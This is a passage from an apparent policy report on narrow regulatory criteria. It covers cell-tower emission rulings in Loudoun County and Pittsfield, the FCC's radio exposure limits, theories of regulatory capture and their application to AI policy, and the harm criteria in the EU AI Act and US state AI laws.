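The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided the case on April 3, 2014 (Justia, *T-Mobile Northeast LLC v. The Loudoun Cty. Bd*, 2014). It upheld the refusal of the bell tower and ordered the county to permit the silo. The trial judge had found substantial evidence for the board's objections to the silo's appearance, and the appeals court accepted that the board's valid reasons would have been enough on their own. But they did not excuse the violation, because the board had also acted on a ground that Congress had forbidden.

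The county argued that only Miller had relied on radiation as a reason. But the whole board had voted on his amendment and put it in the written decision, and other supervisors had asked about radiation at earlier hearings.

The judges refused to send the decision back because they expected the board to delete the sentence about emissions and deny the silo again, with the same worry still influencing the vote. They wrote that this would "mock Congress's prohibition". The planning commission's recommendation made it easier to order the permit directly, because the commission had applied the county's criteria without considering emissions and found that the silo met them.

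One judge dissented. T-Mobile needed two approvals, and the board had cited emissions when refusing only one of them. It had refused the other for lawful reasons, and that refusal alone would have stopped the project. The majority replied that the board had held one set of hearings and passed one motion, so it had made one decision. That description is realistic, but the result was harsh, because the county had to accept a silo that it could lawfully have refused for its looks.

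Loudoun also did worse in court than California had with its nuclear moratorium. Both governments gave a lawful reason, but Loudoun's supervisors added radio emissions, which the law barred them from considering.

### What officials learn to leave out

T-Mobile argued that the board had refused the bell tower out of the same fear of radiation and had used complaints about the view as a pretext. The Fourth Circuit called this speculation. One supervisor had raised health concerns, but the court found no evidence that the board had relied on them. Residents may talk freely about radiation because the Act restricts only what the board does.

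A sensible county lawyer would advise supervisors to let residents speak about radio emissions, avoid the subject themselves, and refuse the tower because of its appearance. This is lawful if they really object to its appearance. Miller gave no examples of officials who had lied, so his accusation proves little about how common the practice is, but the outcome rewarded the kind of silence he complained about.

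The silence also makes written decisions less useful as evidence. If Congress reviewed them to learn how often fear of radiation affects tower permits, it would find many refusals that mention a tower's appearance and very few that mention emissions.

Officials may even avoid questions they are entitled to ask. At a hearing on the silo, Supervisor York asked whether a tower shared by several phone companies would produce more radio exposure than a tower with one. T-Mobile's representative said that it would produce somewhat more but would not create a health risk. The court later cited the exchange as evidence that emissions had concerned the board. Yet the FCC's *RF Safety Program* explains that the federal limits apply to a company's emissions combined with those from other sources. York's question therefore had some bearing on whether the tower would comply with those limits, which the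 county was allowed to consider.

### Pittsfield orders a tower to shut down

The dispute in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, concerned a 115-foot Verizon tower that was already running. The city's zoning board approved the tower, at 877 South Street, in November 2017, and it began transmitting on August 4, 2020, according to the *Amicus Letter* (2023) from MAHB, the state's association of health boards. Neighbours soon reported headaches, nausea and ringing in the ears.

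The city's board of health investigated and issued an emergency order in April 2022. It concluded that the symptoms were consistent with radiation sickness from the tower and declared the tower a public nuisance. Verizon had seven days to request a hearing, or it would have to stop the operations that caused the nuisance. Theodora Scarato of the Environmental Health Trust, which campaigns for stricter limits, told the Hill Country Observer that she believed no local health authority had previously ordered a tower to shut down over documented health effects.

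Verizon sued in federal court on May 10. The board had asked the city council for $84,000 to hire lawyers, but the council put the request aside when it learned of the lawsuit (Polito, *Verizon Asks U.S. Court for Judgment Against Pittsfield Health Board*). The board withdrew its order on June 1. Its chair, Bobbie Orsi, said the order had been "a strategy to have a conversation with Verizon" (Polito, 2022, *Pittsfield Health Board Rescinds Verizon Cease & Desist Order*).

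The board withdrew the order mainly because of the risk of litigation, but its evidence was also weak. Some members pointed out that they had no medical records. Orsi believed that people were being harmed somehow but admitted she did not know what was going on. The residents may well have had real symptoms, but the order also stated that the tower directly caused them.

Courtney Gilardi and five other residents sued in July 2022 to challenge the withdrawal, in a case first known as *Gilardi v. Orsi*. They argued that state law required the board to remove threats to public health. A trial judge dismissed the case. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, affirmed the dismissal on July 23, 2026, in *Courtney Gilardi & others vs. Board of Health of Pittsfield*. Federal law preempted the original order, so the board could not have acted wrongly by withdrawing it.

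The court relied on implied preemption, holding that the order would have obstructed Congress's plan for a single national emission standard. It did not decide whether the order violated the ban, which covers the placement, construction and modification of towers. The board had tried to stop a finished tower from operating. The judges still cited the ban as strong evidence of Congress's plan. A ban on considering a factor can thus restrict local governments in situations that its text does not mention.

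The residents had a respectable counterargument. Under one of the Act's savings clauses, the Act does not displace state or local law "unless expressly so provided", which seems to leave little room for implied preemption. The court rejected this argument in a footnote, citing *Geier*, the airbag case in which a savings clause did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with federal policy.

Pittsfield's residents have few other ways to challenge the tower. Most courts that have considered injury claims over radio emissions within the federal limits have held that federal law preempts those claims too, though the Massachusetts court did not have to rule on one. That court suggested that people who think the limits are too weak should challenge them in federal court. The Environmental Health Trust had already done that and won, but the limits had not changed.

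### Where the limits came from

Unlike X-rays, radio waves carry too little energy to knock electrons off atoms, but at high intensity they heat human tissue. The FCC's limits protect people from that heating. For the general public, they cap absorption at 0.08 watts per kilogram averaged over the whole body and 1.6 watts per kilogram averaged over any single gram of tissue. Scientists have long debated whether weaker exposure has other biological effects and whether any are harmful.

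The FCC first adopted exposure guidelines in 1985. In February 1996 Congress gave it 180 days to make rules on emissions, and the FCC issued the current limits that August. It based them on standards written by an engineering institute, a national standards body and a council of radiation experts, after consulting the federal agencies for health, the environment and workplace safety. It also had to balance public safety with efficient phone service.

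In 2000, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the limits and a related 1997 order in *Cellular Phone Taskforce v. FCC* (reproduced by FindLaw). The challengers had complained that the FCC had not consulted the Environmental Protection Agency about new research before declining to revise the limits. The court thought the FCC could reasonably expect the EPA, which had led federal work on the subject since 1970, to follow the research and raise any concerns.

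This arrangement works only if the expert agency is monitoring the risks. If it has stopped, the FCC will hear nothing from it and may take that as reassurance.

### The 2021 ruling

In March 2013 the FCC asked the public whether it should reconsider its limits. Wireless devices had become far more common since 1996, and the engineering institute had substantially revised its own standard in 2006. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified radio emissions as "possibly carcinogenic". In December 2019 the FCC closed the inquiry and kept the limits. The FCC's *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (2020) did change the methods companies use to show that they comply.

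The Environmental Health Trust and others sued in time, unlike EPIC in its first drone case. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, was one of the lawyers on their brief. The D.C. Circuit ruled partly in their favor, by two votes to one, in *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021).

Judge Wilkins, writing for the majority, found that the FCC had given no reasoned answer to evidence that exposure below its limits might cause harms other than cancer, such as effects on memory or fertility. The agency had relied on statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the total evidence showed no such harm. But the FDA had not explained how it reached that conclusion, and the FCC could not supply the missing explanation by repeating the conclusion. The FCC had also pointed out that no health agency had asked for stricter limits. The court answered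 that the agencies' silence did not show whether they had looked at the evidence. It distinguished *Cellular Phone Taskforce*, which had excused the FCC from consulting other agencies but had not let it treat their silence as a reason to keep its limits.

The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Interior Department about the effect of tower emissions on migratory birds. The court ordered the agency to address the environment, children, long-term exposure and new technology, and to explain why it was keeping its test procedures for phones.

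The court rejected the challengers' argument about cancer. The FCC had explained that a major rodent study exposed the animals' whole bodies to stronger radiation, for longer, than people receive under its rules, and the court found that explanation adequate. The court also rejected the claim that the FCC needed a new environmental study before it could close its inquiry. It did not cancel the limits or set a deadline for the new explanation, and it took "no position in the scientific debate".

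Judge Henderson, who had also written the 2016 drone ruling against EPIC, would have upheld the FCC's decision in full. She examined the studies the majority cited and found them tentative. One review listed 31 studies that found no significant effect on human behaviour and 20 that found some effect, which was an improvement in at least four of them. She thought the FCC could rely on the FDA, which has a statutory duty to protect the public from radiation emitted by electronic products.

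Her analysis may defend the limits better than anything in the FCC's order. The majority accepted that such reasons might have been enough if the agency had given them, but under the principle in *State Farm*, a judge could not supply them afterwards.

### What the evidence supports

Research published since the ruling is mostly reassuring. *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, by Pappas, describes 12 systematic reviews commissioned by the World Health Organization. The reviews found that exposure below existing safety thresholds had little or no effect on the risk of cancers such as glioma, a type of brain tumour. They also found little or no evidence that such exposure causes symptoms. Results on fertility in laboratory animals varied widely. A 2024 study that followed more than 250,000 people found no link between phone use and brain cancer. Phones are the largest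 source of radio exposure for most people, so these results also count against a cancer risk from towers.

Some scientists, including Ronald Melnick and Joel Moskowitz, disagree. They point out that one of the reviews concluded with "high certainty" that radio emissions caused cancer in animals. Environmental Health News' *Study* reports their calculation that the limits are at least 200 times too high to protect people against cancer. The calculation deserves a proper answer from the FCC, but it depends on applying animal results to humans, and the large human studies have not found the cancers we would expect if it were right.

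Pittsfield's residents complained of headaches and nausea rather than cancer. In blinded experiments, people who consider themselves sensitive to radio fields have generally been unable to tell whether a transmitter is on, and many report symptoms when it is off. The residents' symptoms can be real even if the tower is not causing them. The Environmental Health Trust's win concerned the FCC's reasoning and does not make the tower any more likely to be the cause.

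### What the FCC has done since

The FCC had apparently not given the court its explanation by the spring of 2026. *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reported on April 1 that the Environmental Health Trust was asking the agency to comply with the ruling. Federal courts can compel an agency to act after unreasonable delay, but the challengers would have to sue again, and courts are usually patient with agencies.

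Meanwhile, the FDA has withdrawn some of its support for the FCC's position. In January 2026 it removed several web pages about phones and radiation. According to *HHS Says It Will Start Study on Cellphone Radiation* (Stieber, 2026), one of them had stated that the weight of the evidence did not link phone emissions to health problems, much like the statement the FCC cited in 2019. A spokesman for the health department, which includes the FDA, said the pages contained "old conclusions" (Broadband Breakfast, *RFK Jr. 'Very Concerned' About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study*) but did not cite a finding that those conclusions were wrong.

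On September 17, the health department (HHS, 2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on electromagnetic fields, including personal stories from people who believe phones or Wi-Fi have harmed them. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer whom Pappas interviewed, expects these stories to reveal very little, because anecdotes cannot replace a careful review of all the studies. The FCC could do such a review itself, or adopt another agency's review and explain why it agrees. Either would satisfy the court without any change to the limits.

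The FCC has moved faster on the companies' requests. On September 30 it voted to reduce environmental reviews, which can take months, for wireless projects (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). Under the FCC's draft, most equipment installed under a spectrum licence would no longer need a review. The exposure limits have worked partly through these reviews, because a company that expects to exceed the limits must prepare an environmental assessment. But the limits do not depend on the reviews alone, because in 1996 Congress separately ordered the FCC to make emission rules.

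### The case for the ban

Congress had good reasons to stop cities from weighing radio emissions. A phone network needs many small areas of coverage that fit together, and each antenna's reach depends on its power. If every town set its own emission limit, companies would have to design their networks around town boundaries, and some places would get poor service or none. A House committee predicted in 1995 that uniform requirements would give consumers lower prices and more choice. Gaps in coverage can also be dangerous, since people rely on mobile phones to call an ambulance.

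The other reason for the ban is public fear. Few council members can judge a study of radio exposure, and frightened voters can sway them. Without the ban, many towns would probably refuse towers over a danger that the evidence does not support, and neighbouring towns would lose coverage too. Even Pittsfield's health board, which took its duties seriously and investigated before it acted, claimed far more than it could prove.

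These arguments justify a single national standard and a ban on local exceptions, but they do not justify leaving the standard unexamined. A revised standard would still be uniform, because every town would adopt it at the same time. A well-explained review would also be the best response to unfounded fear, since people who are told that nobody may discuss their concern locally will want to know that somebody has examined it nationally.

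The Act gives cities deadlines measured in days but sets no schedule for the FCC to review its radio emission limits. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires the EPA to review its main air pollution limits every five years. Those reviews often run late, but opponents can sue when the EPA misses a deadline. The Environmental Health Trust could sue the FCC in 2020 only because the agency had chosen to open an inquiry and then issued an order closing it.

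### If only the central body can act

The lesson for AI is limited. If a legislature stops local bodies from acting on a harm, new evidence can lead to a binding change only if the central body revises its standard. Pittsfield could still investigate complaints and send its findings to Washington, but it could not act on even strong findings itself.

The 2017 SELF DRIVE bill could have created a similar dependence for driverless cars before any federal standard existed. The 1996 Act at least required the FCC to write a standard within 180 days and protected only towers that met that standard.

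An outdated standard would probably do more damage with robotaxis than it has with towers, because driving software keeps changing, while radio waves heat tissue the same way they did in 1996. Local evidence is also much stronger for robotaxis. A firefighter can see which car is blocking the station, but Pittsfield's board could not show what was causing the headaches.

Legislators who want uniform rules could require the central body to review its standard on a fixed schedule and respond to local evidence within a set time, as NHTSA must with petitions. They could also let local powers return if that body misses its deadline. That would give companies, which gain most from uniformity, a reason to press for the review.

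| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| FCC adopts its limits, August 1996 | FCC opens an inquiry into them, March 2013 | 16 years 7 months |
| Inquiry opens, March 2013 | FCC closes it and keeps the limits, December 2019 | 6 years 9 months |
| D.C. Circuit orders a better explanation, August 13, 2021 | Environmental Health Trust still seeking compliance, April 1, 2026 | 4 years 7 months |
| Pittsfield tower begins transmitting, August 4, 2020 | Health board issues its order, April 2022 | About 20 months |
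| Verizon sues, May 10, 2022 | Health board withdraws the order, June 1, 2022 | 22 days |
| Residents sue, July 28, 2022 | Massachusetts's highest court rules against them, July 23, 2026 | Almost 4 years |

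## Regulatory capture and who gains from narrow criteria

Phone companies gain from a law that stops cities weighing radio emissions, and robotaxi companies gain when the commission that licenses them leaves it to others to deal with cars that block fire engines. But a company can benefit from a limit without having caused it, so these gains alone don't show regulatory capture, in which an industry's own efforts steer regulation away from the public interest and toward that industry. Some scholars think narrow criteria are a defence against capture.

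### Regulation as something industries acquire

In the classic argument, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Governments can compel people, which companies can't. Industries want governments to use that power to subsidize them, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, they offer politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Industries often prefer protection from competitors to subsidies, because new firms would enter and take a share of the subsidies.

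Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but no single driver lost enough to justify studying the policy and campaigning against it. The refiners had far more at stake. In this classic account, summarized by Engstrom (2013), capture is a structural problem because some groups find it harder to organize than others.

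Stigler's best example is state limits on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every state had them, and trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler also found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialized in long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. We would also expect legislators who only wanted to protect the highways to allow heavier trucks where the roads were better.

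### A regulator with several groups to please

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman assumed that a regulator wants as much political support as possible and can get it from more than one group. In the simplest version of his model, the regulator sets a price, *p*, which determines the industry's profit, π. Political support, *M*(*p*, π), falls with price and rises with profit. The regulator raises the price until a further small increase would lose as much support among customers as it gained from the industry.

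Suppose a taxi ride in a town costs $10 to provide. Riders take 20,000 rides a day at a fare of $10, and 1,000 fewer for each extra dollar. Their benefit is the value they get from the rides beyond what they pay. Suppose also that the regulator gains one point of support for every $1,000 of benefit to riders and 1.5 points for every $1,000 of profit to taxi companies, because the companies are better organized.

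| Fare | Companies' daily profit | Riders' daily benefit | Points of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $200,000 | 200 |
| $15 | $75,000 | $112,500 | 225 |
| $20 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 200 |

The regulator sets the fare at $15, although riders would prefer $10 and the companies $20. If riders had no political weight, the fare would be $20. People can be in the same position when the regulator may not consider a harm they suffer. For example, a regulator that may not consider blocked streets cannot offer anything to the drivers stuck in them, so it leaves their losses out of its calculation, although the drivers can still complain to legislators.

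Peltzman later softened Stigler's claim without abandoning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's point that even rules with health or safety benefits can reduce competition, because large, established firms can bear the costs more easily than small ones.

The risk of capture also depends on how closely the public is watching. Levine and Forrence (1990), in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda*, start from the premise that voters cannot monitor everything officials do, which leaves officials some freedom. They can use it to favour an industry or to pursue their own idea of the public interest. Favouring the industry becomes riskier once the public is paying attention. On this view, capture is more likely in a staff decision about a passenger safety plan than in California's freeway ban, which followed a widely shared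 video.

### Choosing the winners in advance

Legislators cannot watch an agency all the time. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators use procedures to control it. By deciding who gets notice, who may object, what evidence counts and who must prove what, legislators can "stack the deck" for the groups they want to help. The agency then tends to serve those groups even after the legislators have moved on to other things.

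Texas's law on driverless vehicles makes approvals automatic and suspensions slow, so the procedure favours companies without anyone having to tell the motor vehicle department to do so. Legislators can also use procedure to favour the public, for example by giving NHTSA a deadline to answer anyone who petitions it about a defect.

The theory does not always hold. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested it on a reform of the fees paid to doctors by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. When the agency took public comments, it responded more to doctors who expected fee cuts than to those the reform was supposed to help. A legislature can therefore set up a procedure for one group and find that another makes better use of it.

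### Two opposite predictions

These theories support two opposite predictions about narrow criteria. The first is that they prevent capture, because an agency with little discretion has few favours to give. If it must approve everyone who meets a short list of requirements, neither a company nor its rivals gain much by courting its officials. McCubbins describes an early version of this argument in an essay on delegation. Thomas Jefferson's followers wanted Congress to write specific statutes, because officials with wide latitude to interpret the law would in effect be making it.

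The Civil Aeronautics Board illustrates the concern about regulatory capture. It could refuse to license a new airline if it thought the public did not need one. Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

The second prediction is that narrow criteria result from capture, because an industry persuades lawmakers to keep regulators from considering the harms it causes. The Texas truck limit left officials very little discretion, since they only had to check whether a load weighed more than 7,000 pounds. But Stigler thought the railroads had clearly influenced the law that set the limit.

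Both predictions can be right about the same permit, because narrow criteria make it less valuable to lobby the agency that applies them and more valuable to lobby whoever writes them. That may still be an improvement, since legislators vote in public and companies have to win only once in either direction, but it is bad for people who discover the harm after the vote.

Drafting history is the best way to tell whether narrow criteria result from regulatory capture. If an early draft covered blocked streets and the clause disappeared after companies objected, capture looks likely. It looks less likely if officials narrowed the list to speed up decisions before any company asked them to.

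A legislature that wanted to limit favours would also stop the agency from counting vague benefits. Most of the California Public Utilities Commission's goals for robotaxis are benefits that a company can cite in its own favour. The only harms they mention are emissions and harm to passengers. These goals are lopsided, although the Commission expected the DMV to handle dangers on the road.

How much an industry gains when a regulator can't consider a harm also depends on whether another regulator covers it. The industry gains a lot if none does, but little if a stricter regulator does.

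### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

- a model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

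Lobbying alone does not meet this standard, because the agency might have made the same decision without it. A favourable decision is not enough either, because almost any regulation benefits somebody. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter adds that the industry's and the public's interests may coincide on some questions.

Even a document that seems to admit regulatory capture may be weak evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one interested lawyer expected.

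They also warn that a rule's survival doesn't by itself show that an industry is protecting it, since changing any American law is hard and agencies are often slow. Either industry protection or this inertia could explain why the FCC failed to properly revisit its 1996 radio limits.

The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. Companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the best-documented American example, but even there they think proof that the airlines caused the policy remains hard to find.

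Carpenter and Moss reject the idea that an agency is either captured or not. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with none. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement, whereas Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that kept out competitors. Corrosive capture is more relevant to excluded harms, because it can work through the boundaries of an agency's jurisdiction. Carpenter and Moss point to two federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders.

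The public interest is particularly hard to define here. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online magazine, that one could take it from the statutes Congress has passed, and look for policies that serve the industry instead. This test works reasonably well if an agency has narrowed a broad statute. But if the limit is in the statute itself, as with cell towers, it would pass the test automatically, even if lobbyists had written it.

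### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews, held early that year, with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. The researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in 9.

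Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They worried more about weak rules or none than about strict rules that would shut out small competitors. The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how well each one works. The interviewer had shown them a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so even people who study the subject would struggle to agree on a model of the public interest.

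Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law. Companies and officials often justified these by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call the problem an emergency, but state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Many of the instances would satisfy only part of Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, because they show an attempt at influence but not its effect.

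*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, a strategy known as information capture. In 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture.

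This is good evidence about comments, but it probably understates what industry supplies. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and make its own case in a meeting. The study also did not test whether any comment changed a policy. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

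These studies show that research is far from establishing cause, even for the AI policies that have attracted the most attention. None of them concerns permits for robotaxis or drones.

### Who asked for the three limits

The robotaxi criteria are a plausible but unproven case of regulatory capture. The Commission's 2020 criteria are narrower than its statute, which is arguably a shift away from the public interest. San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego have opposed the narrower criteria. Waymo has defended them, most recently in its 2026 reply to San Diego, but that doesn't show that it obtained them in 2020. To prove capture, someone would need to show from the companies' filings and meetings before November 2020 that the companies sought the passenger focus and that the Commission adopted it because they did.

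The innocent explanation for the narrow criteria is fairly strong. The DMV already judged how the cars drove, and blocked fire stations were not yet a known problem. An industry would struggle to get a harm excluded before anyone had noticed it, although companies testing the cars may have noticed it first. The Commission's slowness after 2023 is more suspicious, because by then it had the fire department's reports. Even so, the 38 letters supporting Waymo's first application came partly from disability groups and road safety campaigners, who had their own reasons to want the service.

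The case for capture is weakest for drones. EPIC and its allies asked for privacy rules, and drone companies benefited when the FAA refused. But the agency had never regulated aircraft cameras for privacy, even before there was a commercial drone industry that could influence it. It therefore did not change its policy in the companies' favor, unless the 2012 Act required it to start protecting privacy.

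Florida's drone privacy law deserves more suspicion than the FAA's silence, because it expressly exempts cargo delivery. An exemption that describes one type of business so closely may well have come from that business. It could also have come from a legislator who wanted drone delivery to be available, and only the drafting history would show which.

The industry's role is much clearer for cell towers. In late 1994 the wireless companies' trade association asked the FCC to override local restrictions on towers. The House then passed a bill that would have had the FCC write a national policy on where towers could go. Cities objected, and the final Act left zoning to them but barred them from regulating towers on the basis of radio emissions. The companies got part of what they wanted and the cities kept their power over height and appearance, which is the kind of compromise Peltzman's model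 predicts.

The companies lobbied for a shift in policy and got much of what they wanted. There is no good evidence that the public lost as a result, and the lobbying's success doesn't show that it did, since an industry can lobby successfully for a policy that is also right. The FCC's long delay in explaining its limits is harder to defend, but showing that the companies caused it would take evidence beyond their winning the ban in 1996.

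### When wide discretion protects incumbents

Broad criteria would let regulators consider more harms, but they would also give established businesses more ways to block a rival. If the Commission had been allowed to consider any local concern when San Diego's taxicab advisory committee protested against Waymo, it could have kept robotaxis out to protect taxi owners and said the reason was congestion.

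Cities did something similar with jitneys, private cars whose drivers began competing with street railways in 1914 and 1915 by carrying passengers for a small fare, usually a nickel. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes economic historians who consider jitneys central to the history of urban transport. Many cities soon required jitney drivers to buy licences and expensive bonds, and the street railways were among the strongest supporters of these rules. Some of the safety concerns were real, which made the rules easier to defend.

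AI could give many more groups a reason to try to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry may see AI as a threat to their income, and so might seek to influence a central AI regulator. It treats this as a danger in addition to capture by AI companies. Both could happen at once if an agency were lenient toward the largest AI company and hostile to everyone else's new products.

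New criteria can favour the leading AI company too. Waymo can spread the cost of emergency phone lines and recovery crews over more than 4,000 cars, while a newcomer with 50 would pay far more per car. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who act in haste often rely on dominant technology companies for expertise. A rule about stalled cars that copied Waymo's procedures might be sensible but hard for other companies to meet.

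Regulators can reduce both risks by adding a specific harm to the criteria instead of a general power to protect the public interest. A limit on how many minutes a stalled car may block a fire station would protect people waiting for a fire engine. It would do little for a taxi owner whose only complaint is lost fares, and it would let a small robotaxi company find a cheaper way to move its stalled cars.

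## Criteria in AI-specific laws

A legislature that writes a law specifically for AI can name the harms it wants to prevent, so regulators don't have to fit them into an older word like "safety". The European Union did this in its AI Act of 2024, California in SB 53 of 2025, and New York in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The harms listed in these laws determine which systems carry extra duties, what companies must report, and when an authority can intervene after release. None of the laws generally requires a safety permit before a company releases an AI model.

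### Approval, self-assessment and disclosure

| Law and activity | What has to happen first | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| EU: police identify people in public by live facial recognition | A judge or independent authority authorises each use | Approval |
| EU: a company tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions | A national authority generally approves the test plan | Approval |
| EU: a company sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants | The company checks its own compliance, though some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor | Mostly self-assessment |
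| EU: a company releases one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The company notifies the European Commission and assesses the risks | Notification and self-assessment |
| California: a company releases a frontier model | The company publishes a report on the model and, if it is large, a safety framework | Disclosure |
| New York: a company releases a frontier model | The same, and a large company also files a statement with the state | Disclosure and registration |

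The facial recognition rule most resembles an ordinary permit. Under the AI Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), police may use the technology only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent a specific serious threat, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Before each use, an authority must find it necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

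Companies that sell high-risk systems get much less scrutiny. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites legal research that found these companies largely certify themselves. The paper adds that no major AI framework states in numbers how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement does not work as a safety permit, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives the state no safety ground for rejecting one. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company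 with the $500 million in revenue that makes it "large".

### How the EU's list of high-risk uses can grow

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services such as credit. The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, add a use to Annex III without new legislation. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers eleven criteria, including how many people the system affects, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out, how easily its decisions can be reversed, and what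 benefits it brings. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can then block the addition.

The eleven criteria are broad, but they matter only if the use passes the first test. The Commission cannot add a use outside the eight areas, however harmful it is. It also cannot add a use that causes only financial harm, unless the loss also affects a fundamental right. Adding either kind of use would require an amendment to the Act.

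The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that this does not reduce overall protection.

It cannot use either power yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules nine days before they were due to apply. EU AI Act's *Article 113* now sets these dates:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
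|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, and the power to change the list | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

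The Annex III rules were originally due on August 2, 2026, so the delay is 16 months. Companies and standards bodies get more time to prepare, but the Commission has to wait until late 2027 to respond to a harmful use that the drafters missed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

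### Acting against a system that complies

Most of the regulators in earlier sections had trouble acting against a company that had met every requirement. The EU's drafters anticipated this problem, and Article 82 of the AI Act sets out what happens when a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

A national market surveillance authority, which polices unsafe products, first evaluates the system and consults the public body that protects fundamental rights. If it finds a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection", it must order the company to remove the risk and may set a deadline. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The authority's government immediately informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the order was justified.

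The California Public Utilities Commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion because the company's plan met the existing requirements. Under a rule like Article 82, officials would also have had to consider whether stalled cars endangered the public despite the plan's compliance.

Article 82 would not help a European city with the same complaint, though. The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own safety laws, and Article 82 is not among the few provisions that apply to them. The article also covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it presumably has little practical effect before then.

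### Systemic risk

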